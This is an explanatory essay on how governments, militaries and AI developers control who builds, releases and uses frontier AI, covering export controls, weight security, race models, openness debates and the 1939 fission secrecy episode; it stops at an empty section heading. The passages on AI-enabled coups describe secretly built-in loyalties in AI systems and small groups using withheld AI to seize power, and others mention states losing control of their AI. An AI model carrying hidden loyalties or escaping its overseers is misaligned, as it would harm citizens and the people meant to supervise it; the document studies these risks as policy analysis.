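# Control by states, militaries and companies over who may build and deploy advanced AI

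## What institutions can control, and by what means

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent a letter barring all foreign nationals from accessing two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Their developer, Anthropic, switched both off for all customers worldwide the same day. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it did so to comply with the letter.

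Control over advanced AI is the ability of an institution to decide who may build, study, release or use frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Few organisations make them. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that the United States and China account for about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI. Most other countries rent what those two produce. Governments claim a say because a model that finds software flaws for defenders to fix will also find them for intruders, and because their armed forces want to use the models. Companies also have a commercial motive. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) estimates that training a frontier model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A rival who copies the model avoids most of that cost.

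### The parts of an AI system

A developer trains a model by running learning algorithms over a very large amount of data on thousands of specialised chips. This produces the weights, the numbers that the model learns, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. The developer may then publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight, or keep them and sell access to the model over the internet. All of this takes skilled people. How far an outsider can control each of these parts depends largely on whether it is a physical object, a file that anyone can copy, or something that exists mainly in people's heads.

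Chips are physical objects, and outsiders can control them more easily than the other inputs to advanced AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains why. Large clusters are hard to hide because they use so much power. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the size of one that Amazon's cloud business announced, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Whoever holds a chip can prevent others from using it, by disconnecting it if necessary, and two users cannot use the same computing capacity at the same time. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed. A handful of firms also dominate the design and manufacture of the best chips, so a government that wants to restrict supply has few companies to deal with.

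Control through data centres and chips has limits. Satellite images can reveal a data centre but not what its machines are computing, so inspectors depend on the owner's records for that. Controlling chips also restricts training more than use, because training takes tens of thousands of chips, while a single copy of a finished model may run on a few dozen. Serving millions of customers also takes a great many chips, so a government that controls them can more easily prevent a rival from running a large commercial service than prevent a small group from running one stolen copy.

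An owner can keep data and algorithms private, but once they are public, control is close to impossible because deleting the original does not delete the copies. Contracts, intellectual property law and criminal law deter some copying but work poorly across borders. An algorithm is also partly an idea, so an engineer who understands it can write the code again from memory. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), developers now publish fewer algorithmic insights for commercial reasons, and securing these insights against theft is probably more neglected than securing model weights.

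Expertise is even harder to control. Confidentiality agreements can forbid employees to disclose particular secrets, but they do not stop researchers from taking general know-how from one employer to the next. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) illustrates this movement with the figure that 47 per cent of top AI researchers in 2022 had done their undergraduate study in China. Inspectors cannot count expertise as they count chips, and in free societies privacy and freedom of association limit what a state may do to the people who have it. The main control that states do have is over visas. Skilled people can also exert control themselves, as when protests by Google's staff led the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a US defence contract.

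Weights are harder to guard than the other parts because they embody the whole investment in chips, data and labour, yet are stored as a file that lets a thief skip the research. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from the developer Google DeepMind, observes that training involves so many teams that many people have access to the weights. RAND, a US research institute, has defined five levels of security for weights. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), no company in 2025 met the third level, at which a developer could probably stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights up to December 2025, but a competent thief has no reason to announce a success. Weights also get out in other ways, such as the leak of a Meta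 language model in early 2023, described in a press report that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites.

Specialists disagree about how well model weights could be protected. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls security against the strongest states implausible and recommends only enough to keep out terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes confining the weights to a few guarded data centres, but says that protection against the most capable states could take many years. Specialists agree, however, that nobody can recall weights once they have been published.

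The provider of a running AI system can end access at any moment, leaving the customer with only past outputs. A competitor can train its own model on those outputs, a technique called distillation, and so acquire some of the original's abilities. Woodward and Rogoyski contrast this control over access with the Cold War, when Western governments coordinated restrictions on machines and blueprints bound for the Soviet bloc. They describe a shift "from controlling things to controlling relationships". A state that runs open weights on its own computers does not depend on such a relationship, but it still depends on someone to publish the next model.

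### The means of control

Through **classification**, a government legally restricts information to people with clearance and a need to know. The main US rules are those of Executive Order 13526, in the Information Security Oversight Office's *Classified National Security Information* (2009). An authorised official may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced, if it belongs to a listed category, and if the official can identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. The categories include scientific and technological matters relating to national security. Basic research not clearly related to national security is exempt, and officials may not classify anything to restrain competition. On a plain reading, the order therefore does not cover a model that a company trains for its own purposes, but it may cover one that the company builds for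 a defence agency.

**A secrecy order** forbids a private inventor to publish an invention or patent it openly. The US Patent and Trademark Office notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes the process. If the head of an interested agency believes publication would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue the order. It lasts a year, and the agency can have it renewed each year. An inventor may petition to disclose the invention or to end the order, but the patent office forwards the petition to a defence agency, which decides. One type of order mainly prevents unlawful export and leaves the inventor fairly free to use the technical data, while another requires the application to be handled like classified material.

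According to official figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, 6,471 invention secrecy orders were in force at the end of the 2024 fiscal year. The government imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before. Most orders concern inventions made with government support, as the Federation of American Scientists (2016) noted of an earlier year's total. The orders apply to patent applications, so they don't cover AI methods that a developer keeps as trade secrets.

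**Export control** requires a government licence to send goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or persons. In the United States, the Commerce Department runs the system for civilian technology with military uses. If a foreign engineer in a California office receives controlled technical knowledge, the law treats this as an export even though nothing has crossed a border. This is called a **deemed export**. The department can write general rules, such as those on AI chips, or send an "is informed" letter telling a single company that it needs a licence for a particular item. It is doubtful how far this power covers remote use. Three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, held that a foreigner who uses cloud software receives no export if no technology or source code is transferred. The June 2026 letter was based on the opposite view, as the law firm Mayer Brown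 points out in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*.

**Domestic licensing** requires a developer to get permission before it trains or releases a model. Only a state with suitable legal powers can impose it. One much-discussed proposal would require a licence to use large amounts of computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* records this proposal and critics' objections that licences would shut out new competitors and concentrate power, and that the licensed firms might capture the regulator. A duty to notify is milder, since the developer informs the government and can proceed unless stopped. China's internet regulator oversees a working system of algorithm filing and security assessments, which *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes as centralised monitoring.

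**Purchasing terms** are the conditions that a government writes into its contracts. It can demand unrestricted use of a model or refuse to buy. The harshest form in the United States is the supply-chain risk designation, which excludes a supplier's products from specified government systems and contracts. The government blacklisted Anthropic in this way in 2026 after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The supplier is still formally allowed to sell to everyone else, but it can lose other customers too. Defence agencies often buy AI through contractors who build it into larger systems, as *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes, and a contractor that wants to keep its government work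 has reason to avoid the excluded supplier.

**State ownership** of computers lets a government decide directly who uses them and for what, instead of making rules for private owners. The US Department of Energy has long run supercomputers, Japan spent nearly a billion dollars on one called Fugaku, and the United States, Britain and the European Union all fund public computing for AI. Ownership also makes classification easier, since work done by or for the government meets one of the tests in the executive order.

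**A company's own limits on release** require no law. A developer can keep its weights closed, refuse customers, or give a selected group access first. In April 2026, Anthropic allowed only a few dozen security vendors and technology firms, along with the US government, to test its Mythos model, according to a second legal analysis on Mondaq. These limits bind only the company that adopts them, and it can drop them at any time.

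The table shows which parts each means of control acts on. A dash marks where a means gives little or no direct control over a part.

| Means and who may use it | Chips | Data and algorithms | Skilled people | Weights | Access to the running system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification: authorised officials | — | Work the government owns, controls or commissions | Duty of silence for those with clearance | Same condition as for data and algorithms | Users with clearance, if the system is classified |
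| Secrecy order: patent commissioner, at an agency's request | Designs in a patent application | Methods in a patent application | Inventor may not disclose the invention | — | — |
| Export control: Commerce Department (US) | Shipments abroad | Technical knowledge and software sent abroad | Deemed exports to foreign nationals | Transfers abroad | Disputed |
| Licensing: a state with legal powers to impose it | Large-scale use | Filing and assessment | — | Permission to publish | Permission to offer the service |
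| Purchasing terms: government as customer | — | — | — | Conditions on models it buys | Conditions of use; exclusion of a supplier |
| State ownership: the state | Public computers | Work done by or for the state | Public employees | Models the state holds | Allocation of use |
| Limits on release: the developer | Its own computers | Trade secrecy | Confidentiality agreements | Decision to keep them closed | Choice of customers |

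### Stopping the building, stopping the release, choosing the users

Public debate about "controlling AI" conflates three powers that different institutions can hold. One is the power to stop someone from building a model. Institutions exercise it mainly by restricting access to chips, because data, ideas and people are much harder to withhold. US chip controls are an attempt to use this power over foreign developers.

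If a model's release is banned, its developer can still use it internally, and so can any agency that obtained early access. A ban may therefore widen the gap between insiders and the public even as it protects the public from misuse. It also does not slow rivals building similar models elsewhere.

Choosing who gets access is a separate power, and perhaps the most politically useful, because whoever holds it can trade access for concessions. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary access scheme. Developers may show the government a model up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it, and may select those partners together with the government. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing for developing or releasing models. The Congressional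 Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as a gap, since a major developer could decline to take part.

Using one power can also have the effect of another. The June 2026 letter concerned access, but it effectively halted release because Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones.

### Oversight by the military and oversight of the military

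Military oversight is the supervision of AI development by defence or intelligence bodies. Executive Order 14409, for example, establishes a class of "covered frontier models", those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency within the US defence department, decides which models qualify after consulting civilian officials.

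Legislatures, courts and inspectors supervise the defence and intelligence bodies themselves. A presidential memorandum issued three days after the order directs those bodies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own staff, and the Congressional Research Service notes that Congress may examine how they carry this out. Such a check is needed because the NSA helps to decide which models count as dangerous and belongs to the same establishment that wants to use them. The NSA's test is secret, and developers see the assessments only "as appropriate". People without clearance can see that a model has been held back but cannot judge whether it should have been. People who lawfully hold classified information may challenge its status before an impartial official or panel, but that procedure covers only whether the information is properly classified, not whether the agency judged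 the model well.

### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on how long any of these means works. Formal models can show what effect secrecy or concentration has if developers behave as the model assumes, but not whether they do behave that way. The nuclear archives and the record of attempts to stop publication in cryptography and influenza research document what officials feared and what happened next, although the nuclear cases are a limited guide to AI because uranium is much harder to copy than a file. Experiments and statistical studies come closest to isolating the effect of secrecy on later invention, but most cover fields older than AI. Measurements of how quickly other developers match a leading model bear on AI directly, but they use test scores as a proxy for ability. For the disputes of 2025 and 2026, orders, contracts, court filings and company statements establish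 who claimed which power and when. They are much less reliable on motives, since the companies are defending their business and the governments keep part of their reasoning secret.

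## Theory: what models and arguments say about secrecy, openness and concentration

A developer that hides its work makes that work harder to copy. It also leaves its rivals unsure how far ahead or behind they are, and theorists disagree about whether that uncertainty makes a race for a dangerous technology safer.

### A race in which precautions cost speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a ceiling µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is x − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability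 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster caused by any team at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The ceiling µ measures how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting. When µ is high, the gaps in skill are usually too wide for a weaker team to close by dropping its precautions. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

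Suppose two teams have e = 1 and µ = 2, and team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.2. The outcome depends on what the teams know.

- **Neither team knows any capability, even its own.** Each has an even chance of winning. If a team trims its safety slightly, it wins a little more often, but it also runs more risk in the half of cases that it would have won anyway. These effects balance at s = µ/(en), where n is the number of teams and s cannot exceed 1. Here s is 1, so both teams take full precautions, A wins and no disaster follows.
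- **Each team knows only its own capability.** The equilibrium is s = x/(en − e + 1), which here is half of x. A chooses 0.75 and B chooses 0.6. A wins, with a 25 per cent chance of disaster.
- **Both teams know both capabilities.** B would give up all its precautions to win, which would bring its score to 1.2. To stay ahead, A has to cut its own safety to 0.3, the gap between the two teams. The chance of disaster is 70 per cent.

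If B's capability is instead only 0.3 and both teams know this, A can take full precautions and still win, so the risk falls to zero. If A knows only its own capability, it sets its precautions at 0.75 as before, and the risk stays at 25 per cent. Information about a rival's capability therefore reduces the risk when the teams are far apart and increases it when they are close. The table gives the chance of disaster in this case and three others, averaged over all possible capabilities and calculated from the paper's formulas.

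| Setting | No capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

It is often safer for each team to know only its own capability. Such a team takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When teams also know each other's capabilities, a small gap between the two best teams is enough to produce a large risk. The exception is the third row, where skill counts for less, hostility is moderate, and disclosure lowers the risk.

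Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams should keep what they know about their capabilities secret where skill or enmity is high, and share more where both are low. The best reason to doubt this advice, which they also give, is that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement to slow down would need. In the table, two bitter rivals who keep their capabilities private face a 33 per cent risk, while two less hostile teams that disclose everything face 23 per cent. Secrecy that makes rivals more hostile could therefore leave everyone worse off.

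### When the weaker side can win

In *Racing to the Precipice* the higher score always wins, but real research involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) replaces this rule with one in which better performance only improves a state's odds of winning. How much it improves them depends on a parameter m, called decisiveness. By the paper's formula, a state that leads by 0.1 wins half the time when m is 0, about 62 per cent of the time when m is 5, and about 88 per cent when m is 20.

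This change can reverse the result about information. With two states, enmity of 0.9 and a ceiling of 1.44, private knowledge is safer when m is above about 6, and public knowledge is safer below that. When luck plays a large part, two states that know they are closely matched gain little by cutting corners, so they go back to taking precautions, but a state that knows only its own weakness still has reason to take risks. Private knowledge is never safer than complete ignorance, where states don't know even their own capability, but no government can choose to be ignorant of its own programme.

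Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as research matures, as the race for the atomic bomb did once physicists could estimate how much uranium a bomb needed. That would favour disclosing capabilities early in a race and concealing them later, but it is hard to know which stage a race has reached. Developers who believe that victory is close will behave as if m were high, even if they are wrong, so Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype can add to the danger.

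The paper illustrates the model with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its missiles but did not show them, and the US Air Force privately believed it was far behind. The United States built quickly, and learned in 1961 that it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The satellite Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a close rival, and it also made the Americans hurry. These cases fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it because they were chosen to illustrate it. The space race also carried less risk of a shared disaster than the kind of race the model describes.

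In one extension of the race model, the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. Each side then takes fewer precautions, because it bears the whole burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit. This seems closer to the real situation in AI than a race in which only the winner can cause a disaster, since a developer that comes second will usually release its model anyway.

The size of the lead also affects the risk. In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise research on this question as finding that a wider gap lowers the risk between mild rivals but raises it between bitter ones. A government that widens its lead by withholding chips or knowledge therefore cannot assume it has made the race safer. *The IAEA Solution* explores a bargain in which the leader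 shares other discoveries if the laggard agrees not to pursue the dangerous one. Whether the bargain holds depends partly on how far apart the two are.

### Openness now and openness later

The race models are about who knows how capable a rival is. Publishing research changes what rivals can do as well as what they know. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, separated the near-term effects of such openness from its effects at the end of a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

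He expects almost any increase in openness to do good in the short run, because code and algorithms cost almost nothing to copy, so more people can use them. The longer-term effect on the pace of research is less clear, because a firm that has to share its ideas earns less from them. Some incentives remain, since researchers like to work where they can publish, and a company that gives away software can sell related services.

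Openness looks more dangerous near the end of the race. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. Bostrom imagines a leader that needs six more months to build and test a way of controlling its system. In a tight race, waiting that long may let a less careful team take the lead. The same problem arises if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

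Bostrom weighs against this the danger that closed development lets a small group capture the benefits of advanced AI. In *Clopen AI*, an early response to his paper, Krakovna (2016) called that fear justified. Openness also brings in outsiders, who may notice dangers that the developer has missed. Developers can fool themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its performance, because performance is constantly tested. Bostrom is more sceptical that many competing AIs would keep one another in check, because open development could lead many developers to use the same design, and all their systems might then have the same flaw.

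His conclusions differ according to what a developer discloses:

- **Methods for making AI safe:** sharing them is plainly good, as long as it does not give away much else.
- **Goals and governance:** openness is generally welcome. Rivals who expect to benefit from the winner's success have less reason to rush, which amounts to a lower e in the race model.
- **Capabilities:** the effect is mixed. Disclosure helps society prepare, but it may also intensify the race. It also shows a government when and where to intervene if it wants to take over a project.
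- **Science and source code:** early openness costs little, since the knowledge would probably spread anyway before the final stage. Late openness could remove the leader's chance to pause. It also makes a state takeover less likely, since it leaves less secret material to seize.

Bostrom points out a weakness in a developer's plan to start open and close up later. If the developer can stop sharing whenever it likes, its openness doesn't guarantee that it will share the benefits of advanced AI. His overall judgement also depends on whose interests count. People who care mainly about those alive today have more reason to want AI sooner, and hence to favour openness, than people who give equal weight to future generations and worry most about extinction.

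Supporters of open models disagree with giving priority to a distant race, as this analysis does. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers the near-term dangers of proprietary AI "considerably higher" than any imagined catastrophe from the misuse of open systems. He is concerned about a world in which a few companies' systems filter what everyone reads and sees. His argument is strong if advanced AI arrives gradually and many people can adapt to it, but weaker if a single system could give its owner a decisive lead, which is what worries Bostrom.

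### When publication helps defenders

Criminals or hostile states can misuse AI even without a race. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders, and when the reverse is true.

Publication helps an attacker only if the attacker could not have got the knowledge otherwise and can put it to use. The people it helps most are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it, a range called the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what a developer releases. A scientific idea mainly helps experts who had almost reached it themselves. Code helps less skilled people, and weights help those who cannot afford to train a model. How much publication helps defenders depends on whether a remedy exists, how many people will look for one, and how easily it can spread.

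Publishing a software flaw tends to help defenders, because engineers can often repair it within weeks and send the repair over the internet to every affected computer. Attackers may well find the flaw on their own, so keeping it secret offers little protection. Disclosure helps defenders less when a flaw is hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks. Publishing detailed knowledge of how to enrich uranium helps defenders even less, because the design of a centrifuge doesn't help anyone protect against a nuclear weapon.

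Shevlane and Dafoe think that many misuses of AI resemble the locks more than the software. Criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and which no software update can change. Software that detects synthetic voices may not solve the problem either. It would have to listen to ordinary calls and would sometimes flag real people, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will harm security in a significant share of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

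A common objection to withholding research is that someone else will soon publish it. After OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 language model in 2019, two master's students at Brown University made and released their own version to show that delay was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe answer that researchers should ask which rule they would want the whole field to follow, since each researcher could otherwise excuse publication by pointing to the next. That answer works only if the field can keep to a common rule, and it does little to restrain a capable state or a company that rejects the rule.

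The paper also leaves out benefits of publication unrelated to security, such as economic growth, scientific progress and civilian control of science. These may make research worth publishing even if it slightly helps attackers. LeCun's case rests largely on such benefits.

Models that find flaws in software fit neither pattern well. The flaws can be repaired, which favours defenders, but a model can find them faster than the software's owners can repair them. This is a reason to let defenders use such a model first, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but a weaker reason to keep any defenders waiting for long. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a similar compromise for open-weight models, with several tiers of release based on risk assessment and demonstrated safety. It also found that developers have no common standard for deciding when to release weights, so for now each company would set its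 own tiers.

### One national project or several developers

If secrecy and a comfortable lead make advanced AI safer, a government might try to secure both by running the work itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States would and should take charge of building superintelligence, because "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). He argued that start-ups cannot protect such a system from Chinese spies, that private firms should not command it, and that a secure lead over China would give the project time to deal with safety problems. In the same year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI),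 AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work.

The race model gives this plan some support. With e = 1, µ = 2 and no knowledge of capabilities, the chance of disaster falls from 60 per cent with five teams to zero with two. A merger can also pool skill and remove the pressure that domestic competitors put on one another. But Chinese developers would remain outside it, and they might compete harder once the United States treated AI as a military programme.

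Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson considered these effects in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They found it unclear whether centralisation would make the race less intense overall, because it might reduce competition among Western firms but increase competition with China. They also found the effect on security unclear, because a government project could spend more on protection but would attract more determined spies. They tentatively concluded that centralisation would be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. The strongest objection is that companies can concentrate power too, and voters cannot directly remove a chief executive. Having several developers protects against this only if none gets far ahead and someone supervises them all.

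In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rivals to stop any attempt at dominance before it succeeds. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tries to build a superintelligence that would give it mastery over the others, its rivals sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and then, if necessary, with physical attacks on data centres. The rivals have reason to do this whether they expect the state to succeed or to lose control of its AI. To keep deterrence stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend clear rules on escalation, data centres far from cities, and enough transparency for states to see what their rivals are building. They also favour some secrecy, because they want governments to keep chips and model weights away from terrorists.

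Deterrence of this kind works only if a state can detect a dangerous project, recognise the point at which it must act, and stop the project without starting a war. A government could mistake a large commercial training run for a bid for supremacy. Specialists dispute whether the scheme can meet these conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites, among others, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who set out changes he thinks the scheme would need. Sabotage is still a serious objection to Aschenbrenner's plan, because concentrating a government's work in a few guarded sites makes it easier to attack.

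Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind such a project are also reasons against it. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, including the power to defeat a nuclear deterrent, then Russia and China should regard an American project as a threat to their survival. Secrecy does not solve this problem. If spies can penetrate the project, rivals keep pace by stealing from it, and if spies cannot, rivals may attack it. China might refrain if it expected to win the race itself, but then the race would be close, and the United States would no longer have the lead that was supposed to allow time for safety.

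In one model, states deciding whether to race to build advanced AI face a trust dilemma. For example, each state might get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state then prefers to hold back if it expects the other to hold back, and to race if it expects the other to race, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would race whatever the other did. With these payoffs, a state does better on average by holding back if there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will hold back too.

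The conclusion depends on the reward for racing alone. If it were 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If it were more than 10, the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think the reward is low, because even the winner may face war, an AI it cannot control, or the collapse of its own democracy. Someone who shares Aschenbrenner's confidence that a careful American project could avoid these dangers would estimate a much higher reward. Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is rational because the United States sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control of its own AI, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not.

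Later papers disagree in the same way. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the case for racing has severe problems even if one accepts much of its advocates' outlook and considers only the national interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium. But in the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players who fear coming second can keep racing no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. If leaders see defeat by a rival as no better than extinction, a higher risk of extinction may not stop them from racing.

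### Secret access and the seizure of power

A successful project would also concentrate power at home. Katzke and Futerman note that an AI able to overwhelm foreign armies would give the few people who control it a similar advantage over their fellow citizens. A race makes this worse because the developers must work fast and in secret, which leaves the public and its representatives little chance to object.

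*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, develops this argument. Anyone who seizes power today needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. AI systems that can do their work would remove this obstacle. The paper describes several ways this could happen. A head of state or a company could openly make AI systems loyal to one person. Someone could secretly build in a loyalty that would remain as the military and the government adopted the systems. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan, develop weapons or manipulate opponents.

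Secrecy matters most in the last case. Outsiders who do not know what a system can do cannot prepare a defence or demand safeguards, and a legislature cannot question a programme it does not know about. A lead of a few months could be enough if AI research speeds up once AI systems do much of it, because the leading group might then have far more capable systems than anyone else. If progress is steady, others will probably catch up before the group can act.

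Defenders of restricted access can reply that wide access is also dangerous. Bostrom gives the example of a cheap engineered microbe that is far easier to release than to stop. If many people can make it, someone probably will eventually. A secret programme can also have supervisors from several branches of government, while a company may answer only to its board. These are good reasons not to publish everything, but they do not justify letting a single agency or firm control a system. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose a middle course in which several institutions that can check one another share access to powerful systems, and outsiders learn what those systems can do. Secrets would be harder to keep under this arrangement, since each additional institution adds people who could leak them.

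### Lead times, leaks and the price of safety

None of these arguments establishes how large a lead is in practice. Suppose Bostrom's figure of six months for control work is right. A developer nine months ahead could pause, do the work and still lead by three months, unless rivals stole its weights at the start of the pause. A developer four months ahead would lose its lead before finishing. If the work took a year, even a nine-month lead with perfect security would be too short. Measured lead times can narrow the estimate, but they describe past models, and a state could hide a much longer lead.

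Leaks also change which model applies. A government may believe it is in a race with private information when a spy has already told its rival everything, and so misjudge the risks the rival will take. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave espionage and voluntary disclosure to future work, and they concede that decisiveness is hard to quantify.

In the race models, every precaution slows a team down, and how much it does so may matter most of all. Even close rivals can take a precaution that adds only a few days of testing, and in that case secrecy adds little protection. But if a precaution makes a system a hundred times slower, a leader may need a lead of years or an agreement with its rivals before it can take that precaution without falling behind.

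## Nuclear weapons: the archival record of secrecy and military control

The race models assume that a developer can hide its work if it chooses to. In 1939 a few physicists tried to hide research that could lead to an atomic bomb. They needed every laboratory capable of the same experiments to agree, and one in Paris refused.

### Physicists try to censor themselves

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that neutrons could split the uranium atom, a process called fission. If each split atom released enough neutrons to split others, it would start a chain reaction, which might drive a power station or a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had feared something like this since 1933. He had patented the idea in Britain and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps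 one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists found scientific secrecy alien, and they suspected that he wanted the patent to make money.

In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart used letters and interviews to reconstruct what happened when Szilard tried again. In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris group, that physicists in New York might agree to stop publishing and that he would send a cable if they did. Weeks passed without a cable, and Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot without mentioning secrecy. In March the Paris group published its finding that fission releases neutrons. Fermi, Szilard and their colleagues at Columbia had just found the same thing.

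Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to accept a majority decision, and the Columbia group asked the *Physical Review* to delay its papers. Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf then cabled Paris with a full proposal. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals to establish who made each discovery first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and a competing group in Washington promised support.

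Joliot and his colleagues rejected the plan in early April. They believed in open science, and they doubted that everyone would keep to a pact whose only visible supporters were two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. They also needed credit for their discoveries to raise money for nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. Even if the pact held, they expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union. An American news release had also wrongly reported that the Washington group had found the neutrons before them, so the secret seemed to be out.

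On 22 April 1939 the French team published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. One of them warned the British government, and three others wrote to ministries in Berlin. Weart considers Szilard's effort to keep such results secret a disastrous failure that had nearly succeeded. But the secrecy pact could have hidden only measurements. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of reactions to the discovery, describes the possibility of a bomb as common knowledge in 1939.

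After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, though Americans carried on. The US government's uranium committee took no action on secrecy, and an admiral at its April 1940 meeting suggested that the scientists censor themselves. Szilard had already held back a paper. More importantly, a senior Columbia physicist asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite, a common material, was suitable for building a reactor. German scientists later made the same measurement, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, a much rarer material that they never got enough of.

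In June 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, turned these private requests into a system. As chairman of a National Research Council subcommittee, he asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee cleared the harmless papers for publication and circulated the rest to a few researchers. Breit expected the withheld papers to be published eventually with their original dates. Within weeks this voluntary prepublication review covered all American fission research, partly because nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office and partly because France was collapsing. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the main laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed the plan.

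Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war, but the German programme had other weaknesses. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, who wrote the history *Stalin and the Bomb*, says that Germany's armaments minister asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg in 1942 what resources a bomb would need. Heisenberg named a sum so small that the minister concluded the physicists were not serious.

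### What the silence revealed

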